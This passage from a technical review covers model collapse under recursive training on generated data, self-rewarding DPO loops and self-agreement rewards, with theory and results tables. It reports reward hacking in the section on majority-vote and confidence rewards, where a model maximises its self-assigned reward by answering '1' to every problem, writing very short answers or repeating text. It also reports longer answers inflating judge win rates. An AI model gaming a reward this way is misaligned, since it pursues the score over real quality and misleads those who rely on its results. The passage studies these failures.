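Recovery in the limit can still be far too slow to matter. For a constant generated share $\alpha$, the squared error of the mean falls at these rates as the pool size $N$ grows:

| Generated share of each batch | Squared error falls as | Growth of the pool that halves the error |
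|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | $1/N$, as with real data alone | 2 times |
| 50% | $\ln N/N$ | slightly more than 2 times |
| 75% | $1/N^{0.5}$ | 4 times |
| 90% | $1/N^{0.2}$ | 32 times |
| 99% | $1/N^{0.02}$ | about $10^{15}$ times |

When generated examples make up less than half of each batch, they make the error larger but do not change how fast it falls. Above half, the error falls more slowly as their share grows.

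Turgeman and Tirer simulated this with 20 real examples at the start and 10 new examples in each of 100,000 rounds. When most of the new examples were generated, the error rose before it fell. It rose by 25% when 90% of them were generated and by 62% when 99% were. With no new real data, the error rose by 74% and stayed there. In a run of realistic length, the result with 1% real data among the new examples is therefore much closer to the result with none than one would expect from the theorem alone.

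Identifying the real examples would help most when they are a small but not negligible minority. With a million examples in the pool and 90 to 95% of each batch generated, training on the real examples alone would reduce the squared error about a thousandfold. The benefit is smaller when 99% of each batch is generated, because the pool then contains few real examples.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. With some new real images in every batch, image quality stayed above its starting level. Without new real images, quality never improved, but its decline was bounded. When the share of real images was small, improvement stopped after a while, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may explain this.

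### Whether accumulation prevents collapse

The main objection comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They argue that mixing real and generated data leaves a permanent loss, even when the generated share is small. They too use linear regression, but the generated examples come from a fixed source with the wrong weights. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

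$$\sigma^2\frac{d}{N}+p^2c^2$$

where $N$ is the total number of examples, $p$ is the generated share and $c^2$ measures how far the source's answers are from the truth. More data reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. Collecting more of the same mixture therefore stops helping at some point.

How soon that happens depends on the share of generated data. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ both equal 1 and half the data is generated, the permanent error is 0.25, which equals the ordinary error at four examples per input. With 1% generated, the permanent error is 0.0001 and starts to dominate only beyond 10,000 examples per input. The paper uses 1% as its example of a harmful share, and *Context Collapse* cites 0.1%, but the formula has no threshold. Improvement must still end, though the remaining error can be tiny when the share is small.

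Dohmatob and colleagues also considered more careful ways to mix the data. Lowering the weight of generated examples doesn't solve the problem, because with enough data the best weight for them approaches zero. Another method is to retrain repeatedly on a mix of real data and new examples from the latest model, keeping the share of real data fixed. When half the data was real, the error fell at the normal rate again, but after five rounds it was still higher than when training on the real half alone.

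If the share of real data in that method approaches zero, the error rises by about one unit per round. Dohmatob and colleagues present this as a warning about rapidly accumulating generated data. But the newest model produces all the generated examples in each round, so the loop behaves as if data were being replaced. This result therefore does not contradict the limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved for loops that keep every batch.

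Their experiments partly support the theory. Networks that classified handwritten digits stopped improving when the training data included generated labels. For GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, generated text slowed improvement but did not stop it, though the researchers expected it to stop with more data. Generated data often degraded larger models more, whereas the theory predicts the opposite in some ranges of model and data size.

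Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit as the loop continues, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether more data keep reducing it. In the regression example, an accumulating loop has an error of 1.63 units after 100 fits, which is close to its limit. If all 100 batches had contained real labels, the error would have been 0.01 units, so the loop's error is 163 times as large.

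That comparison may be unfair, since someone who runs such a loop usually does not have 100 batches of real data. The realistic alternative is to stop after the first model, which would also have been better in the regression example, with an error of one unit instead of 1.63. Accumulation makes the loop safe to continue, but running it has no benefit in this example. Any benefit would have to come from something the example leaves out, such as selecting good answers or filling gaps in scarce data.

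An earlier exchange shows the same difference in emphasis. Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded from their work on image generators that a fixed set of real data only delays an inevitable decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues re-examined the one relevant experiment and pointed out that the error levelled off when data accumulated. They acknowledged that Martínez and colleagues had found fast deterioration despite accumulation, but this seemed to happen only when each round added twice as much generated data as the pool already held.

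Researchers define collapse in several ways. Kazdan and colleagues reserve the word for models that deteriorate until they are useless. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a change in scaling laws, the regular patterns by which error falls as models and datasets grow. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) compares a model's error with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data, and calls it collapse if the ratio of the first error to the second grows without limit.

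The table applies three of these standards to endless loops, using the results for regression and bell curves. It counts only random sampling errors.

| What counts as collapse | Replacement | Accumulation, real data only at the start | Accumulation, constant share of new real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | Yes | No | No |
| Estimates never recover the truth | Yes | Yes | No |
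| Error falls more slowly than with real data alone | Yes | Yes | Only if at least half of each batch is generated |

The last column is consistent with *Strong Model Collapse*, which found a permanent loss at any constant share of generated data. That paper's generated data came from a source that never improved. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, new real data also improve the generator, so its later examples are closer to the truth.

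Average error can miss some kinds of damage. Shi and colleagues report that image generators increasingly copy their training images even when data accumulate. Choosing more varied training images slowed this trend.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines a step that often comes before training, in which a program ranks thousands of possible inputs and keeps only the most relevant. One of the paper's datasets has 4,088 gene measurements for 71 samples. If generated labels change the ranking, the program may discard an important input, and no later model can use it. Accumulation prevents this only if the ranking based on the pooled labels still places the important inputs above the others. Otherwise, adding data makes the program more likely to produce the same wrong ranking. Keeping a constant share of real labels preserves part of the correct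 signal, but the ranking does not become more precise unless the sample grows.

### Several models learning from one another

In practice, models often train on the output of other models as well as their own. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second learns from the first. In each round, a model trains on new data from all its sources and discards the old data. Real data and any model that no longer changes count as stable sources.

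They prove that a group of models collapses if it keeps retraining without a stable data source, direct or indirect. Every model that learns from such a group, directly or through other models, also collapses. All other models avoid collapse by the ratio standard above. The proof covers linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, provided that each source supplies at least some fixed share of the data.

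A model can therefore train entirely on generated data and remain stable, if its sources ultimately depend only on real data or unchanging models. A model with access to real data can still collapse. In one of their examples, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. The fourth model collapses however large its share of real data, as long as a constant share of its data comes from the other model.

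A small change to the network can make every model in it collapse. In another example, four models learn from one another and from a fifth model that never changes, and none of them collapses. If the fifth model starts learning from one of the others, it stops being a stable source and all five collapse, even though one of them still receives real data. An agent and a judge that train only on each other's outputs would likewise have no stable source, whereas a frozen judge would count as one. But a stable source may still be wrong, and the theory does not cover a frozen judge with its own bias because it assumes that every model started from data about the same truth.

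Collapse in this theory may also take a very long time to become noticeable. Suppose the squared error of an isolated group grows by one unit per round, and another model takes 1% of its data from that group. Squared error scales with the square of the share, so the group adds about 0.0001 units per round to the other model's error, or one unit in about 10,000 rounds.

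## Why self-rewarding gains shrink after a few rounds

In a self-rewarding loop, the model usually learns from the difference between the best and worst of several answers to the same prompt. It can improve this way without being shown any correct answers, as long as its own answers differ in quality and the judge can tell which are better. Both conditions become harder to meet as the model improves.

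### The original method

Most later studies use the method from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) as their baseline. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on two small sets of seed data: 3,200 prompts with human-written answers, and 1,630 example judgements, each giving a short justification and a score out of five. An earlier fine-tuned version of the model wrote the judgements, and the team kept those that ranked the answers the same way people had.

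Each self-judged round then had four steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote new prompts. This model never changed.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer three times, and the team averaged the scores. The five points covered relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. DPO then trained the model on these pairs.

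Yuan and colleagues tested three successive models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The models won 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% of the comparisons. Yuan and colleagues call these three iterations, but the first model was trained only on the seed data, so the results cover two rounds of training on self-judged answers.

Besides the fixed model that wrote the prompts, the loop also relied on Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to compare answers from versions of the model saved every 200 steps. The team used these comparisons to decide when to stop training, which could have hidden any harm that began partway through a round.

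The win rate rose by almost the same amount in both rounds, 5.4 percentage points and then 5.1. But the odds of winning rose by 65% in the first round and 41% in the second, so by that measure the gains were already shrinking. The answers also became 42% longer in the first round and 64% longer in the second, which may have raised the win rate, because judges tend to favour long answers. Meanwhile, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

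Llama 2 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so these scores are only of historical interest. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and expected the improvement to level off in practice.

### Why similar answers teach the model less

For one pair of chosen and rejected answers, $y^+$ and $y^-$, the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how the weights move, is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big)$$

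Here $\hat r$ is the gap that DPO widens, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, and $\sigma(\hat r)=1/(1+e^{-\hat r})$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ controls the size of the update. It equals one half at the start of every round, before any updates, and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers.

The last bracket gives the direction of the update. If the two answers are identical, the bracket's terms cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. If they share only their opening words, the terms for those words cancel, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

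Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, extend this to answers that are merely similar. They prove that

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big\| \le C\,\|h^+-h^-\|$$

where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers. As these representations converge, the gradient vanishes, provided that $C$, which can differ from pair to pair, does not grow too fast.

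In practice, training may not stop. Two paraphrases still contain different words, so DPO can keep training the model to prefer one wording over the other. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so weaker gradients do not necessarily mean smaller steps. The weights can keep changing while less and less of the change reflects a real difference in quality.

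### When judging errors outweigh real differences

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation $q$ of 1, and the judge's scores add random errors with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.5. If both follow bell curves, the share of a scored gap that is real, on average, is

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+s^2}=\frac{1}{1+0.25}=80\%$$

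Now suppose each round makes the answers more alike and reduces $q$ by 30%, while the judge's errors stay the same size.

| Rounds completed | Spread of true quality | Spread of scores | Real share of a scored gap | Chance that the higher-scored of two random answers is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 66% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 49% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 32% | 69% |
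| 6 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 5% | 57% |

After six rounds, the scores still vary almost half as much as they did at the start, but the average true difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers has shrunk by a factor of 33. Someone watching only the scores might miss this decline. Sampling more answers per prompt would widen the gap between the best and worst scores, but the share of that gap that reflects a true difference in quality would stay the same.

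Real judges can be this unreliable from the start. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) studied self-rewarding in models with about 7 billion weights. Models of this size judged poorly when prompted for a score, so the team instead scored each answer by how much training had raised its log-probability. They had successive models rank the same five answers. The model after the first self-judged round agreed with its predecessor on both the best and the worst answer for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from two random rankings. After the second round, the figure was 12%.

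The table shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. In the rows marked "outside scores", a separate reward model and the tests' training labels replaced the self-assigned scores.

| Model and scores | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, own scores | 80.2 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3, outside scores | 80.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2, own scores | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
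| Llama 2, outside scores | 49.4 | 58.9 | 59.4 |

Llama 2 could clearly still learn, since better scores raised its accuracy by ten points. With its own scores, it lost nine.

*CREAM* reduces the influence of unreliable rankings. It also trains on each pair with the labels reversed, and gives the reversed pairs more weight when the rankings from two successive models agree less. This partly cancels the update. The method raised the final averages to 83.4% for Llama 3 and 50.5% for Llama 2. It cannot correct a bias that both models share, because their rankings will agree even though they are wrong.

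### Four rounds of the standard method

Wang, Wang and colleagues ran the standard self-rewarding method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for four rounds, with new prompts in each. GPT-4o-mini, as an outside judge, scored the answers the model had chosen and rejected. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank ninefold over the four rounds, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar. If GPT-4o-mini's errors are unrelated to the model's own, the ninefold drop is a fair estimate of how much the true gap in quality shrank.

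The paper describes the result as a training collapse, but its full results show slower improvement. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the advantage of longer answers.

| Model | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
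| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 20.0 | 29.4 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 11.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 20.2 | 21.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 12.7 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 26.2 | 25.5 |

The smallest model barely changed. The other four gained an average of 6.9 points in the first round, 2.7 in the second, 1.5 in the third and 1.4 in the fourth. The third-round gain came entirely from Mistral. The few declines are small, given that a win rate of 20% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Without the length adjustment, all four models improved in every round.

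The proposed remedy maintains a score gap between the chosen and rejected answers by letting them come from different models. The method also samples answers from the original seed-trained model and uses the worst as the rejected answer if it scores lower than the current model's worst. It then trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs, samples from it, and uses its best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher than the existing choice. Because each round trains two models, the researchers compared two rounds of this method with four of the standard one.

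The 8-billion-parameter Llama reached an adjusted win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for the standard method. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5, which reached 34.0% compared with 21.5%. The advantage was only three points for the 70-billion-parameter model, and the smallest model gained almost nothing.

Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. When the team used them without the future model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 14.4%, 21.0%, 24.8% and 25.7% over four rounds. These scores are higher than the standard method's, but the last round still added only 0.9 points. A narrowing gap between chosen and rejected answers is therefore probably not the only reason gains shrink.

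Weak judging is another likely reason the gains shrink. When a 13-billion-parameter outside judge replaced self-scoring in the standard method, the win rate after four rounds was 28.9% instead of 19.7%. But the win rate adjusted for answer length hardly changed, so much of that gain may have come from longer answers.

### Runs that get worse

Some runs do decline. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DICE, which starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO on an existing preference dataset. DICE scores each answer by how much the previous round of training raised the answer's log-probability, minus a penalty for length. The paper compares this with Yuan and colleagues' approach of prompting the model to give a score out of five. The table again shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

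| Model and scoring | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Zephyr 7B, prompted score | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted score | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |

All four runs scored lower in the third round than in the second, although the drop was negligible for Zephyr with prompted scores. DICE lost about seven points with each model, which was most of its earlier gain. Chen, Liu and colleagues call this a known problem and cite Yuan and colleagues, who reported improvement only up to their third model. But that team stopped there, after two self-judged rounds, so their results can't show whether a third round would have made the model worse.

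DICE also mixed the original preference data into every round. This data made up half of the training pairs for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3, but it did not prevent the decline.

Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that gains may shrink because every round reuses the same prompts, and that new prompts might help, but they did not test this. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a related effect in reinforcement learning. As the model improved, it began to earn the same reward for every answer to some prompts, and then learned nothing from them. By step 80, the researchers had found 443 more such prompts. This would explain why progress slows on a fixed set of prompts, but not why a model gets worse.

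Studies give mixed evidence on whether using new prompts prevents the drop. Wang, Wang and colleagues used new prompts in each round of their four-round runs and saw no comparable drop. But the *CREAM* experiments also divided their prompts between rounds, and Llama 2 still fell from 48.0% to 40.1% in the second round. New prompts are evidently not enough when the scores are poor. A direct test would repeat the third round of DICE with new prompts and change nothing else.

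The reference model may matter too, since most of these loops replace it every round. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary iterative DPO's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. When the reference was a weighted blend of all earlier models, the third-round win rate was 38.8%.

### Runs of five or more rounds

*Mind the Gap* (2024) concludes that self-improvement without new information typically levels off after two or three rounds, regardless of model size. It suggests this may happen because the model settles on wrong answers to some questions and loses the variety needed to correct them. Few self-rewarding experiments run long enough to test this.

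*CREAM* extended its comparison to five self-judged rounds and reports that its method helped prevent longer-term decline. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO on a different task, putting a language model's internal activations into words. The first few rounds brought large gains and later ones brought smaller gains, while the output became more repetitive. The paper therefore uses the version that did best on validation data instead of the last one.

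The clearest exception is a ten-round run in *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). One model writes tasks, another answers them, and a judge that also trains in every round scores the answers. With a 4-billion-weight base model, average scores rose throughout, from 44.9% to 54.4% on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. Two earlier systems, one of which used majority-vote rewards, peaked after two rounds.

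When Chu and colleagues froze the judge, the system kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing at 52.7% and 16.4. They conclude that the answering model had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish.

Two details qualify *J-Zero*'s ten-round result. The judge began as a ready-made reward model from outside the loop, so the system did not rely only on its own judgement. The rounds were also very short. The answering model trained for 15 gradient steps per round, or 150 in total, whereas a single round of DICE had 300. Steps in the two methods are not directly comparable, but ten rounds of *J-Zero* may change the model less than one would expect.

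### Telling the causes apart

When gains shrink, the judge may be giving all responses the same score, which leaves no training signal. The scores may still differ, but for reasons that have little to do with quality, which makes the signal noisy. Or the model may still be improving, but the benchmark is too easy to show it.

The training signal can vanish because the model's answers become alike. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which an answer's score is its log-probability under the current model. Once the model almost always gives the same answer, two samples will usually have the same score, so comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from, whether that answer is right or wrong.

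Differences between scores can also vanish because the scale is too coarse. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning of a model in training and gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. Those 573 samples may well have differed in quality, but their identical scores didn't show it. Counting ties reveals this problem, and a finer scale or direct comparisons between answers may solve it.

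A noisy signal is harder to notice because training continues as usual. Reinforcement learning that divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as DeepSeek-R1 did, can amplify the noise. Two answers with scores of 0.90 and 0.91 then get nearly the same advantages as two with scores of 0 and 1. *J-Zero* uses this kind of training and picks the tasks on which scores vary most. Its frozen-judge version still levelled off, perhaps because the remaining variation no longer reflected quality.

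Comparing the judge's judgments with human ones can show how noisy they are. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's agreement with people was only 0.32 when it scored whole solutions to mathematics problems, but 0.88 when it compared two versions of a single step.

The same study shows that benchmark scores can be misleading. With the standard self-rewarding method, a 72-billion-weight model averaged 57.1% on six mathematics tests after seed training, then 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8% over three self-judged rounds. The final drop comes entirely from two small competition tests, on which the model solved six fewer problems out of 70. On GSM8K, it stayed near 93% and had little room to improve. But it gained only about two points on OlympiadBench, a harder test where it started at 42%, so limited room to improve cannot explain the whole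 plateau.

Replacing the scores with correct answers for one round is the most direct way to test whether the scores are limiting a model's progress. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports such a test with a 4-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Three rounds without outside labels raised accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%, with diminishing gains. One more round with correct answers raised it to about 53%, so neither the model nor the benchmark had reached its limit after the first three.

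## Why rewarding a model for agreeing with itself eventually fails

Some loops reward a model for agreeing with itself instead of using a judge to grade its answers, on the assumption that an answer it gives often or confidently is probably right. Over one round, this can work almost as well as using correct answers (the two differed by only 0.6 percentage points in the medical loop described earlier), but longer runs often end in collapse.

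### Rewards made from agreement and confidence

The most common way to reward a model for agreeing with itself is the majority-vote reward. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program finds the most frequent final answer. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, and its wrong attempts are split evenly among six answers. The most common answer among 32 attempts will almost always be right, so training towards it can raise accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%. If one wrong answer instead accounts for 60% of attempts and the right one for 30%, the same training usually pushes accuracy towards zero. The method therefore helps overall when the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, which is common in mathematics.

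Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model assigned while writing, so they need no vote. Some reward text whose tokens the model assigned high probability. Others reward low entropy in the model's distribution over each next token.

None of these rewards depends on whether an answer is correct. With many samples per prompt, the average majority-vote reward is approximately

$$\text{average over prompts } x \text{ of } \max_a \pi(a|x)$$

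where $\pi(a|x)$ is the probability that the model gives final answer $a$. A model that always solves every problem scores 1, the maximum. So does a model that answers "1" to everything, and it doesn't even need to read the problem.

### From early success to one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training long enough to see this happen. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, which generated 32 solutions to each of 16 problems at every gradient step. For comparison, they also trained a version with correct answers, and tested both on competition problems outside the training sets.

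With either 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 from past AIME competitions, majority-vote training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy and matched the peak accuracy of training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, the two methods performed similarly at first, so a comparison that stopped at step 400 would have shown little benefit from using correct answers. But majority-vote accuracy peaked at about 400 to 600 steps, at around 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then fell.

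As accuracy fell, the model's self-assigned reward and its KL divergence from the original model both jumped. By step 1,200, the model was answering "1" to every problem, surrounded by unrelated words and symbols. The reward depended only on the final answer, so little besides a weak KL penalty discouraged the nonsense around it.

Overfitting to repeated problems cannot explain the start of this decline, because it began before any problem was repeated. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, about half of one pass through the collection. On MATH, accuracy collapsed only when training continued beyond two passes. Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion weights, also collapsed on DAPO.

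Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable for as long as they ran it with two methods, one of which was to take majority votes from the original model and keep those labels fixed. Answering "1" to every question then earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. Accuracy was similar to the peak reached when labels were updated during training, so updating them had brought little benefit.

The other approach was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems. This worked over three passes, even when the team chose the problems by how often the model agreed with itself, which requires no answer key. The self-assigned reward quickly reached about 0.9, leaving the model little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues caution that collapse could still happen with more training.

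### Better settings delay the collapse

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether poor settings alone caused the problem. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five different rewards. For each reward, they varied the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per problem, the KL penalty and the number of weight updates per batch of solutions.

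Some settings greatly affected how long the model lasted before collapsing. With majority voting, it collapsed within 180 steps when using 32 solutions per problem, but lasted a full pass through the data, about 270 steps, when using eight or fewer. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most helpful settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes.

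The model collapsed fastest, within 20 steps, when He et al. made 64 separate updates from each batch of 64 problems. They blame outdated rewards, since the model changes between scoring its solutions and learning from the last of them. But those 20 steps contained up to 1,280 weight updates, about as many as the longest run, so the model may have collapsed sooner largely because it received more updates per step.

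The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What earns a high score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most frequent final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average | Gradual decline, with little improvement beforehand |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over next tokens | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
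| Probability | High product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 on the probability reward and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty on length, but the model can then raise the average by repeating text, because repeated text is easy to predict.

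He et al. conclude that all such rewards eventually collapse, unlike rewards grounded in outside checks. Self-certainty is a partial exception in their results. It stayed stable when they varied the number of solutions or the updates per batch, and a KL penalty prevented its collapse. Those tests lasted only about one pass, so they don't prove that self-certainty is safe, but they do show that "inevitable" is too strong a word for its collapse.

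How soon training collapses also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions remained stable throughout. He et al. propose using the time to collapse to measure how well a model would respond to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Small sets of problems are safer

He and colleagues then varied the number of training problems, keeping each run at 600 steps with 32 problems per step. With 32 or 128 problems, training remained stable. With 512 or more, the self-assigned reward rose as its agreement with the correct answers fell. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The 32-problem runs never collapsed, and the 512-problem runs always did.

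One might expect the opposite from overfitting, because the model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times but each problem in the largest set only about once. With the smallest set, the model soon gave the same answer to each problem every time, so training had almost nothing left to change. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057, about half the value for 512 problems.

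The model stayed stable even when the labels were bad. The team chose 32 training problems on which the original model's most frequent answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model give those wrong answers more consistently, yet its accuracy on two outside competition tests improved. The early gains therefore cannot all come from learning correct answers to the training problems. Training probably also made the model more consistent on other problems, where its most frequent answer was more often right.

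The boundary between 128 and 512 problems is specific to that experiment. Shafayat and colleagues trained on 919 AIME problems for ten passes, about 570 steps, without a collapse.

### What sharpening explains

He and colleagues explain their results by sharpening, the movement of probability towards outputs the model already favours. Suppose each update maximises the majority-vote reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current model. The best possible update multiplies the probability of every solution by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If $p_k$ is the probability of the majority answer after $k$ updates, then

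$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three updates and reaches 99% after five, whether or not it is correct.

Real updates move only part of the way to this optimum, so the theorem assumes that each one covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance. It also assumes that the majority answer never changes. Under these assumptions, $p_k$ converges to 1, and once it is close, each update multiplies the remaining gap by at most a constant below 1. If every update reaches the optimum, that constant is $e^{-1/\beta}$. He and colleagues only sketch a similar argument for most of the confidence rewards, and the argument doesn't apply to self-certainty.

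A KL penalty with a moving reference, like the one used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, does not limit the total change. A penalty measured from the original model would limit the total increase in the odds to a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. But at $\beta=0.005$, the strength He and colleagues tested, this factor is $e^{200}$, which is too large to be a practical limit.

Sharpening explains why gains end, but not the collapse. If the majority answer is initially right on 60 of 100 problems, the theorem predicts that accuracy on all 100 will end at 60%. That is usually higher than the original accuracy, and the theorem gives no reason for it to fall afterwards. For a model to answer "1" to everything, the majority answer must change on almost every problem, which the theorem assumes never happens.

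The assumption does hold when a model trains on one problem at a time. In tests by He and colleagues on four problems, using 1,024 solutions per step, the majority answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to over 98% after 50 steps. They also trained on 25 problems separately with a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three of them. The collapse must therefore depend on something that happens when a model trains on many problems together.

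### A race between separate problems and a shared bias

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes that this missing element is a bias shared by all the problems. Any weight that makes one answer more likely everywhere receives a learning signal from every problem, whereas a weight that affects only one problem receives a signal only from that problem.

The argument starts with a single problem that has two possible answers, plus and minus. The model chooses plus with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the logit. A logit of 0 means even odds, and 0.5 means a 62% chance of plus. The model answers the problem three times, and each answer in the majority earns a reward of 1.

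In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a rewarded plus raises $z$ in proportion to $1-p$, and a rewarded minus lowers it in proportion to $p$. On average, the effects of two-to-one votes cancel. Unanimous votes remain, with probabilities $p^3$ and $(1-p)^3$, so the average push on the logit is

$$F(z)=p^3(1-p)-(1-p)^3p=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is always toward the answer the model already gives more often. It grows until $z$ reaches 1.32, where the model answers plus 79% of the time and $F=0.096$. It then weakens because the model rarely gives the other answer.

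Now let $N$ problems share a bias $v$, so that problem $i$ has the logit $z_i=u_i+\lambda v$. The part $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, and the coupling $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared bias affects it. With learning rate $\eta$ and time $t$ in gradient steps, the logits move on average as

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\overline{F}$$

where $\overline{F}$ is the average push over all problems. The factor $1/N$ appears because each problem supplies only that share of the training examples.

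Suppose half the problems start at $+a$ and half at $-a$. Their pushes cancel, and the shared bias stays still. Now let random sampling shift every logit slightly towards plus, by an amount $w$. Problems that already favour plus become more confident and push harder, while those that favour minus become less confident and push less. The average push is no longer zero:

$$\overline{F}=\tfrac12\big[F(a+w)-F(a-w)\big]\approx F'(a)\,w$$

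where $F'$ is the slope of $F$. The shift therefore feeds its own growth, at a rate of $\eta\lambda^2F'(a)$, for as long as $F'(a)$ is positive. This growth ends once the separate problems have sharpened past 1.32. They move towards that point at a rate of $\eta F(a)/N$, so a larger set takes longer to reach it, while the shared shift grows just as fast as before. Dividing one rate by the other gives

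$$\frac{d\ln w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Adding this up from the starting value of $a$ to 1.32 gives the total amplification,

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\ln\frac{0.096}{F(a)}$$

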